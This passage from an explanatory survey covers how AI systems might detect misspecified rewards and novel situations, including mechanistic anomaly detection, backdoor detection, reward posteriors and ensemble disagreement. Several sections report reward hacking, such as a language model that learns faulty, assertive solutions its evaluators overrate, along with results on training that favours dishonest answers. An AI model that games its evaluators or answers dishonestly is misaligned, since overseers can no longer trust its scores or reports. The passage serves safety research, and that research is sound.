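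### Does the predictor contain the answer?

The forecast may look the same in both cases, but the predictor's input differs because it also includes the proposed actions, which the evaluators can't follow when a plan is complicated. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not forecast what a tampered camera will show. They therefore propose training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation.

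Inspecting a system's computation can reveal a difference between two situations only if something that enters the system differs between them. If the input and the stored memory are identical, a deterministic program performs exactly the same computation in both. For example, a robot that receives only two terrain labels, both reading "target", contains no hidden information about lava, but a robot that computes those labels from a camera image might contain some.

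Even when the predictor has the information, training may not produce a reporter that reveals it. People can provide reliable answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter fit those answers. What Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on every training question as long as the people labelling the data make no mistakes. If the video is later faked, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. They resemble the two sensors in Lavaland, except that ordinary training selects only one reporter, so there is no second one whose disagreement could trigger caution.

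Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose the evaluator's feedback is perfect throughout training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of one that answers honestly. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

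The paper's title overstates its first result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also applies only to training methods that select systems purely by their behaviour. It wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest systems for some other reason, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a system's internals as a subject for further work. Their proof also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which is doubtful if the designer never thought of lava.

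### Looking for an unusual reason

An engineer may be able to use the internal computation without translating it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. On a trusted set of recordings, the forecast shows a diamond because light reflects off an object that stays in place. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture is the same but this explanation no longer applies. That is true even of an atom-for-atom replica, because its atoms did not stay in place.

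This approach looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary novelty detection looks for unusual inputs. It would flag a familiar-looking input that the model handles differently, but not a strange input that the model handles in the usual way. Applied to a reward planner, it would check whether a high reward came about in the same way as the high rewards in training.

One of the proposed test problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Two sensors each record whether a single cell is on, the first at (25, 25) and the second at (75, 75). In all the training data, when the second sensor records an "on" cell exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has travelled between them. A detector should distinguish this from two separate gliders that happen to arrive at the right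 times. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, but a model that predicts them from the starting grid should compute them differently.

The proposal was incomplete. The Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and thought it quite possible that nobody would find a way to discover explanations for large models. Researchers have since experimented with more practical methods.

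In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named someone like "Bob". They fitted detectors to the models' internal activations on easy Alice questions, then tested them on hard questions with new names. One detector, based on directions in which the test data vary unusually, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B.

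The most relevant questions for the faked camera are those where Alice and Bob give the same answer, because only the route to the answer differs. The same detector scored 0.926 and 0.806 on these, but it may have been responding to something about the names instead of the reasoning. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues varied the names, detection became harder, or at least no easier, on all but one dataset. The detector had also been fitted partly to unlabelled test questions, including Bob's. Detectors fitted only to trusted questions did modestly worse, and a robot that has not yet met lava has only trusted data. On Llama, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8 and often close to chance, and no detector worked well across all models and tasks.

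Activations may be the wrong thing to examine. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods for decomposing a network identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test the weights directly. They make many small random changes to a trained network's weights and, after each one, record its error in reproducing its original answer to a new input and its errors on a set of trusted inputs. If these errors rise and fall together, the new answer probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. A weak correlation counts as a warning.

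The method was tested mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network to change its behaviour. On language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even when the models' activations had been disguised to defeat other detectors. On an image-model benchmark covering seven attacks and four datasets, its average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Evidence that it also detects out-of-distribution images is preliminary.

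Backdoors may be an unusually favourable test. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise the damage to normal performance would reveal it. An attacker therefore has a reason to create a separate mechanism, but nobody trains one for lava. If the planner processes lava with its ordinary machinery for the target, the correlation is strong and there is no warning.

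The two-sensor planner makes this concrete. Suppose an engineer applies the same idea to its linear reward, making random weight changes of equal size in every direction and comparing the resulting changes in value. The correlation between two cells is

$$\frac{\phi(s) \cdot \phi(s')}{\|\phi(s)\|\,\|\phi(s')\|}.$$

When sensor A reads lava as grass and sensor B reads it as the target, the lava has a correlation of 0.5 with real grass, 0.5 with a real target and 0 with dirt. It matches no familiar terrain well, so the method would raise an alarm, as the reward spread already does. When both sensors read "target", the correlation with a real target is 1, so the method would miss the lava, as the reward spread does. To detect it, the engineer would have to apply the method to the networks inside the sensors, where the images of lava and target might still follow different paths before they receive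 the same label.

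## Can the posterior or an ensemble tell that all its hypotheses are wrong?

A reward posterior can't reveal on its own that all its hypotheses are wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares them with one another. Similarly, disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. In both cases, an engineer needs something outside the hypotheses to compare them with.

For two candidate weight vectors and some evidence $D$, Bayes' rule gives

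$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid D)}{P(w_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid w_1)}{P(D \mid w_2)} \cdot \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}.$$

If $w_1$ gives the evidence a probability of 0.5 and $w_2$ gives it 0.0005, the evidence favours $w_1$ by a factor of 1,000. If the probabilities are instead one in a million and one in a billion, the factor is still 1,000, even though neither hypothesis explains the evidence well.

Suppose a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup to a table. She wants the cup kept away from her body, but the robot's only features are the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that she wants the cup close to the table and that she wants it far from the laptop. She chooses one of ten possible movements. Under the table hypothesis, one of the other nine would have been better than hers by one unit of reward, and eight would have been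 as good as hers. Under the laptop hypothesis, two would have been better by one unit, and seven would have been as good.

With the exponential model from inverse reward design and $\beta = 3$, her choice has a probability of 3.4% under the table hypothesis and 2.1% under the laptop hypothesis. After five similar demonstrations, the posterior probability of the table hypothesis is 93%, and after ten it is 99.4%. But a person picking movements at random would make each of these choices with a probability of 10%, so random behaviour explains the evidence better than either hypothesis. The posterior can't show this, because random behaviour isn't one of its hypotheses. Its spread shrinks with every demonstration, which makes the planner less cautious.

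### A push away from the person

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in robots that learn from physical corrections. In the main example, a person pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people, and the push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table. The robot therefore learns that she wants objects carried close to the table, and it moves closer to it for the rest of the task.

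The standard learning rule changes the weights in proportion to $\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)$, the difference between the features of the corrected and original paths. The sideways part of the push changes no feature, so this difference reflects only the accidental downward part.

Bobu and colleagues use the person's effort to detect such mistakes. If she had wanted only to lower the arm, she would have pushed straight down. Their method calculates the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

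$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. A high $\hat\beta$ means that the push was an efficient way to change something the robot has a feature for.

An arm with seven joints has $k = 7$. Suppose that lowering it requires a downward push of 2, in made-up units. If the person pushes down by 2 and wobbles sideways by 0.5, $\hat\beta$ is 14. If she pushes sideways by 10 and happens to push down by 2, $\hat\beta$ is 0.035. The robot uses examples of both kinds of push to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the correction concerned one of its features. The lower that probability, the less the robot changes its weights, and at zero it doesn't change them at all.

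To collect such examples, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup it was holding. They then calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been with different features missing. $\hat\beta$ was close to zero when the feature being corrected was missing and significantly higher otherwise. Corrections of a missing feature also noticeably changed the features the robot still had, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

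They then tested the method while the robot was learning, again with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct (the cup's height above the table in one, its angle in the other). In these tasks, the new method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones than the standard rule did ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the right feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. The study is small, but the method seems to prevent some wrong lessons without interfering with correct ones.

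### When random behaviour is the best explanation

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot infers $\beta$ together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If every candidate objective fits best with a $\beta$ near zero, which represents random choice, none of them explains the person's behaviour. The paper calls the inferred $\beta$ the robot's situational confidence.

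This works only if all the weight vectors have the same length. Otherwise, doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions, so a low $\beta$ would not be evidence that all the hypotheses are wrong.

Bobu and colleagues illustrated the method with a robot arm that had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table, the posterior peaked at the right weights and the highest $\beta$. After a person's less precise demonstration, it still peaked at the right weights, but at a lower $\beta$. A third demonstration, also perfect, was meant to keep the cup away from a person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The posterior was then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

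The robot can signal a problem if the most likely $\beta$ is below a threshold for every candidate objective. It can then stop and ask the person what she meant, or ignore her input and continue with its task. At $\beta = 0$, the demonstration is equally probable under all weights, so the posterior equals the prior. In the example with ten movements, the robot with $\beta = 0$ would have kept its original uncertainty about the table and the laptop.

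A risk-averse planner would therefore stay cautious about the features it has but not about people, because none of its features changes when a path passes next to someone's face. The flag protects the person only if the robot responds with something other than ordinary planning, such as stopping.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a more fundamental limit. Sometimes a wrong hypothesis explains the person's input fairly well, so the robot mistakes misspecification for slight noise. For example, if a person is leaning over the arm and wants it farther from her, the most direct push is straight down. That push is also an efficient way to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot concludes with high confidence that she wants the arm close to the table.

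They expect this to happen more often with richer sets of hypotheses, since more of them can fit any one input by accident. They think only much more human input can solve the problem. Each correction may fit some hypothesis, but eventually no single hypothesis fits them all. If the person later pushes the arm upwards from a low chair, the table hypothesis can't explain that push.

Situational confidence also depends entirely on evidence the robot already has. In Lavaland, the designer's proxy reward leads to good behaviour on the training maps, so hypotheses that leave out lava explain that reward very well. Confidence would be high and the robot would not flag a problem, however wrong those hypotheses are about the test maps. The method can detect a missing feature only after a person has reacted to it.

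### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

A robot that learns from a person's choice also has to assume what else she could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

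The same mistake can put almost all the posterior probability on lava being good. Suppose a person has to choose between routes with five and six cells of lava, and takes the one with five. A robot considers two possible weights for lava, −1 and +1, with equal prior probability and $\beta = 1$. If it computes the posterior using her real options, the probability that lava is bad is 73%. If it wrongly assumes that her other option was an equally long route without lava, the probability that lava is good is 99.3%.

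| Assumed alternative | Mean lava weight | Reward spread | Mean − 1 × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cells of lava (correct) | −0.46 | 0.89 | −1.35 |
| No lava (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

With the wrong assumption, the estimate has the wrong sign and the spread is less than a fifth of what it should be. A planner using the penalty rule would therefore seek out lava. Situational confidence wouldn't help either, because "lava is good" gives her choice a probability of 99.3%, compared with 50% for a random pick between the two assumed routes.

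Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from her options, and the robot inferred the weights for lava and for each step spent in the grid. They used entropy to compare the uncertainty of the posterior based on her real options with that of one based on wrong options. When the robot assumed only some of her real options, including the best one, its posterior was too sharp, with an entropy 0.256 lower on average. When it assumed too many options, the posterior was too wide by the same amount, because swapping the real and assumed options turns one error into the other.

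Assuming too few options doesn't always make the posterior too sharp. If the robot assumed that the person had only one option, her choice would carry no information and the posterior would stay as wide as the prior.

The worst results occurred when each set contained routes that the other lacked and the best route was available only in the robot's assumptions, as in the example above. The average loss of reward was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the related types of error, and the largest loss was 24.7. In one case, the robot inferred that the person wanted to stay in the grid as long as possible and touch as much lava as possible. Such cases were uncommon, though. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot usually had an equally good plan.

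They also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal. Her demonstration had to cross lava, and the robot wrongly assumed that she had considered avoiding it by staying away from the goal. The robot's average estimate was very wrong and led to a loss of 0.67, but its posterior was too wide. Freedman and colleagues planned on the average reward, so this uncertainty did not affect the robot's behaviour. A risk-averse planner might have used the uncertainty to do better, but it could not have done so if the posterior had been wrong and narrow.

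One version of the error is easy to detect. If the person chooses something the robot assumed was impossible, every hypothesis gives her choice a probability of zero. Freedman and colleagues suggest the robot should then fall back on a safe default. They also suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because the resulting errors tended to be milder in their simulations.

### More familiar data can make detection worse

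A posterior usually narrows as data accumulate, even if none of its hypotheses is correct. Li and colleagues tested how this affects the detection of novel images. They trained a Bayesian linear classifier on the fixed features of an ImageNet-trained network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the posterior narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting novel images. Its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights.

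The features stayed fixed, so the decline came from the posterior itself, not from feature collapse during the extra training. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, the classifier would have no uncertainty left about its weights. If that uncertainty were the right measure of novelty, its absence would imply that novel inputs no longer exist.

When the reward is linear, the posterior spread that warns of an unfamiliar input shrinks as examples accumulate. Suppose a new input differs from familiar ones by one unit in some direction of feature space, and familiar inputs vary in that direction with variance $v$. If the prior spread and measurement noise are both 1, the spread that this difference contributes after $n$ examples is about $1/\sqrt{1 + nv}$.

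| Training examples | Features vary a lot ($v = 1$) | Features vary slightly ($v = 0.01$) | Features never vary ($v = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last column describes the lava indicator in the simple version of Lavaland. Unlike that indicator, learned features are rarely constant. Even if they vary only slightly in some direction, a large data set removes the posterior's spread in that direction, because the model extrapolates from small variations to large ones. This is correct if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, but the posterior can't show whether it is.

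In the last two rows of the table, the spread in the slightly varying direction is still about ten times the spread in the strongly varying one. A detector that compared the two could still flag the new input as unusual. But the planner's penalty uses the absolute spread. If a dangerous route looks better than the safe one by 0.5, a planner with $\lambda = 1$ avoids it after 100 examples but takes it after 10,000.

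Li and colleagues expect ensembles to have the same problem as Bayesian methods, because adding familiar data also makes separately trained models agree more. Their test with fixed features didn't include an ensemble, but researchers who study reward models have tested ensembles directly.

### Does disagreement predict error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models predicts when the models are wrong. They made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of a data set in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

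They first used disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. If disagreement measured ignorance well, labeling the most disputed comparisons should have taught the model more than labeling random ones. After 4,096 labels, choosing comparisons this way had no significant benefit.

To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on all the data, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42 in their best setting. They calculated that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variation in error. These tests mostly used the same kind of Reddit summaries as the training data, so disagreement predicted error poorly even on familiar material.

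Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several models separately, and speculated that an ensemble with thousands of members might be good enough.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) carried out the first of these suggestions. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each model five times on the same human preferences, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

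The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed more about answers that other models selected or were trained to produce, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two models from different runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same run tended to overestimate the same answers, and still did so at the largest size, three billion parameters.

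Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and had a larger reward model compare the chosen summary with one from the original language model. At the largest size, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The ensemble figures use the average of the five scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average, as a risk-averse planner does, made little difference, and using the lowest score was generally worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, which doesn't require disagreement to be a reliable sign of error.

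Some errors survived in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score highly with an ensemble of separately pretrained members, summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original text. With a reward for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Each member of the ensemble encouraged this when used alone.

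In a task about helpful answers, the share of answers with lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there was no obvious reason in the data to favour them. Only three of the five ensemble members produced this increase when used alone, so the error was only partly shared. The ensemble's average followed those three, and a rule that gave more weight to the other two might have reduced the error.

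Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared errors by how models extrapolate. Disagreement among ensemble members measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but it is too low far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five reward models have learned that longer summaries are slightly better, with an average weight of 0.5 per unit of extra length and a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the penalty rule, a summary with $x$ extra units scores $(0.5 - 0.05\lambda)x$. The disagreement grows with length, but the shared mistake grows ten times as fast, so for any $\lambda$ below 10 a longer summary always scores higher, even when it is far longer than any in the data.

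### What the members have in common

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of what disagreement leaves out. Their judges are reward models or language models that score answers. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ makes an error $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all judges and $u_j$ is individual and independent. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average judge's error and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, are

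$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ moves every score by the same amount, so it remains in the average and cancels out of the disagreement. With five judges, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, the error variance of the average is $1 + 0.1/5 = 1.02$ and the disagreement is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The typical error is therefore about 1.01, but estimating it from the disagreement would give only about 0.28.

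The table compares this panel with three others whose judges are individually just as inaccurate. The last column gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance.

| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance | Disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 judges | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 100 judges | 1 | 0.1 | 1.001 | 0.099 | 1.10 |
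| 5 judges | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.67 |
| 5 judges | 0 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 5 |

The panel with the most disagreement makes the smallest errors. Adding 95 judges to the first panel hardly improves it, so if reward models share most of their errors, the thousands of members that Gleave and Irving considered would not be enough. A higher $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because in this model the judges' disagreement about an answer is independent of their shared error. A larger penalty therefore doesn't lower the scores of answers that all the judges overrate any more than it lowers the others.

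One might hope to find the shared error by a cleverer analysis of the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions or outside evidence. Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality $q$ and the judge's error (leaving aside constant offsets for each question). Take any function $h$ that averages zero over the possible answers, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

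$$(q + h) + (e_j - h) = q + e_j.$$

If five judges all give an answer 7 out of 10, the answer may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 3 and every judge may have overrated it by 4. The scores are the same either way, and so is anything calculated from them. Likewise, when every sample from the reward posterior gives lava the value of dirt, their agreement doesn't show whether that value is right.

The outside evidence must also be good. Afrin and Shihab show that if an engineer measures the judges' errors against one imperfect reference, the reference's mistakes look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two references with independent mistakes would solve this but may be hard to find. When they compared two learned judges from different model families as references, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

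Their small tests with real models fit the theory. In one test, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, on 120 mathematics problems, five judges selected slightly better answers than single judges and overrated the selected answers less. No other way of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, selected significantly better answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this test had little chance of finding a difference. Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much a search over many answers can exploit the error that remains in the average.

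### Would different pretraining solve the problem?

One could reply that these ensembles were too uniform. Models with different designs and training text should develop different features, and at least one might represent a difference that the others miss. Suppose each of five reward models has a 60% chance of giving lava the same representation as dirt. If they always fail together, the ensemble misses the lava 60% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). A model that distinguishes lava from dirt must also give lava a low reward, but under the worst-case rule one such model is enough.

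Eisenstein and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Changing only the random seed across five pretraining runs led to better summaries, even though the runs used the same design and the same collection of web text. More varied models might do better still. But in the task that rewarded factual accuracy, separate pretraining made little difference, probably because every model learned the same easy strategy of writing less.

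Researchers have less evidence about models that differ in more than their seed. Afrin and Shihab used judges from three model families, but each two-judge panel came from a single family, so they draw no conclusion about whether mixing families helps. They also cite recent findings of correlated failures across large model families.

The computation needed to train an ensemble leads developers to use more similar members. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging several specialised components into one reward model, reports that some researchers save computation by giving a single shared network several output layers. Others use LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each member. Both designs keep the common pretrained network that Gleave and Irving suspected of causing the problem.

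Pretraining the reward models differently also can't correct errors in the preference data. If the people who compared summaries tended to prefer longer ones because they had little time to check the content, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to score longer summaries higher.

An engineer who assembles a more varied ensemble can't tell from its scores how much she has gained. Suppose varied pretraining lowers the five-judge panel's shared variance from 1 to 0.5 and raises its individual variance from 0.1 to 0.6. The error variance falls from 1.02 to 0.62, and the disagreement rises from 0.08 to 0.48. But a panel with a shared variance of 1.5 and an individual variance of 0.6 has the same disagreement and an error variance of 1.62.

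## Does planning steer toward the novelty it cannot see?

A planner steers toward undetected novelty when it overrates new plans so much that they look better than familiar ones. If the new plans look ordinary, the planner picks them about as often as they turn up by chance.

In Lavaland, for example, a robot overestimates the reward of lava whether it mistakes the lava for dirt or for the target, but only the second mistake makes it head for the lava.

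Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, of which 900 are familiar, 90 are visibly novel and 10 are undetectably novel. If it is strongly risk-averse, it rules out the 90 because of their high reward spread but keeps the 10, which look as certain as familiar plans. The only novel plans left are then ones it misjudges. However, caution hardly changes the risk of picking one of these plans at random, which is 1.1% among the remaining 910 plans, compared with 1% among all 1,000.

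But a planner takes the plan with the highest score rather than picking one at random. In the table, the scores of familiar plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the 10 follow the same distribution shifted up or down.

| Average score of the 10 plans, compared with familiar plans | Chance that the best-scoring plan is one of the 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0.03% |
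| The same | 1.1% |
| 1 higher | 16% |
| 2 higher | 68% |
| 3 higher | 98% |

The planner can also favor the 10 plans when their average score is no higher. If their average is the same as that of the other plans but their scores vary twice as widely from plan to plan, the chance that the planner picks one of them is about 43%. Such variation is plausible for novel plans, because no training data have corrected the planner's estimates of them.

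Caution also changes which novel plans the planner picks. If all 100 novel plans score 2 higher on average, a planner that ignores the reward spread picks a novel plan 99% of the time, including an undetectably novel one 10% of the time. A cautious planner picks a novel plan only 68% of the time, but every novel plan it picks is undetectably novel. Caution therefore cuts the chance of picking any novel plan by about a third, but makes picking an undetectably novel one nearly seven times as likely.

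A search can even turn detectable novelty into undetected novelty. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimate from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%, so all five members will give some uncertain plans similar scores by chance. If the scores are normal and independent, about 7 in 1,000 equally uncertain plans show less than a quarter of their true standard deviation. The penalty rule favours these plans. A larger ensemble reduces this problem but does not reduce error that the members share.

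### How much can a search exploit?

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much a search can inflate scores. A generator proposes $K$ answers to a question, and a panel of judges selects the one with the highest average score $R$. If $q$ is the true quality of an answer, the expected overstatement of the selected answer satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R - q] \;\le\; b + \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The offset $b$ is how much the judges overrate all answers to the question alike. The number $v$ limits the remaining errors in the panel's average, and the logarithm is natural.

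The proof shows that, for any positive $t$, the expected value of the largest of the $K$ errors is at most $(\log K)/t + tv/2$. This bound is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$.

The panel of five judges with a large shared error had an error variance $v$ of 1.02. With no offset, the limit on overstatement is then about 3.1 for the best of 100 answers and 4.3 for the best of 10,000. For five equally inaccurate judges with independent errors, $v$ is 0.22 and the limit for 100 answers is only 1.4. The limit rises slowly as more answers are searched, so the size of the shared error matters more.

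The result assumes that, apart from the offset, the errors average zero over the candidates, and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The errors needn't be independent.

This is an upper limit, and the overstatement can be much smaller because a search also selects for real quality. If true quality is normal with a variance of 1 and independent of normal errors, the best of 100 independent answers is overstated by about 1.8 on average, rather than 3.1. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings, with 50,000 questions each, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

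The limit also doesn't show that a search favors novel answers. It applies to all errors alike, and a single $v$ has to cover every candidate. Suppose one plan in 100 crosses lava that looks like dirt and is overrated by 98, as in the earlier example, while the planner values the others correctly. Then $v$ has to be about 1,000, and the limit for the best of 100 plans is about 98, which doesn't rule out even the lava plan's error. An engineer who estimated $v$ from 50 sample plans would have about a 60% chance of sampling no lava plans and concluding that the errors were negligible.

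Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guarantee from real data on school mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the safety margin for estimating the variance was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. The guarantee was therefore never tighter than the limit set by the range of possible scores. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

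When a search adapts to earlier scores, the limit still holds only if the errors of each new answer meet the same conditions given everything that came before. A generator trained on the judges' scores can break these conditions by learning which answers the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their result doesn't cover this case.

### Training against four evaluators

A generator trained for long enough can find errors that several evaluators share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

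When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and included empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

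They then used four evaluators: the generator itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward, the average of the four log-probabilities, rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The generator had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

The averaging rule makes this result more striking, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to a very low probability. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 31%. The reward therefore favored solutions that no evaluator rated very low. Still, Rentschler and Roberts didn't subtract a penalty for disagreement. If a minority of evaluators gave "Yes" a lower probability than the rest, a risk-averse reward with such a penalty might have delayed the collapse.

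The experiment is good evidence that optimisation finds shared errors, but weaker evidence of undetected novelty. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the failure to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a text asserts. An evaluator could have this bias even if its internal representation clearly distinguishes the strange solutions from ordinary ones, in which case a separate novelty detector might have flagged them.

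In a further test, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The result suggests that outside evidence about correctness was the main thing missing, but it doesn't show whether the solutions looked novel to the evaluators.

### Does conservative training make exploitation worse?

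Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a model that stays closer to familiar behaviour exploits its reward more, not less. They first trained a language model on recorded preferences, using three strengths of a penalty for departing from the original model (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward.

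The measure of reward hacking was the reward divided by its starting value, minus the true accuracy divided by its starting value. The positive differences over the whole run added up to 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

Even if this pattern is real, undetected novelty doesn't explain it. The three reward models' average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09 as the penalty got stronger. The later training used only their average score, so this warning had no effect on it. Answers from the most conservative version were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, with a cosine distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the least conservative. A detector based on that distance would therefore have given less warning about the most conservative version's answers, even though the reward models disagreed more about them.

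The claim also has weak support. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, but the paper reports a p-value below 0.05. The first penalty's strength also set that of a similar penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conservative offline training.

The measure of reward hacking is a more serious problem. For the least conservative version, the gap fell to about −3 million at one point. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, which turns a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. The gaps were also negative for most of the training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means accuracy grew proportionally more than the reward, which is the opposite of reward hacking.

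Sahoo and colleagues propose that a stronger penalty makes the reward easier to exploit by narrowing the range of the model's answers. But the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, was almost the same for all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82. Their proof also conflicts with this explanation, since it concludes that entropy does not fall as the penalty grows.

### A novelty penalty that seemed to fail

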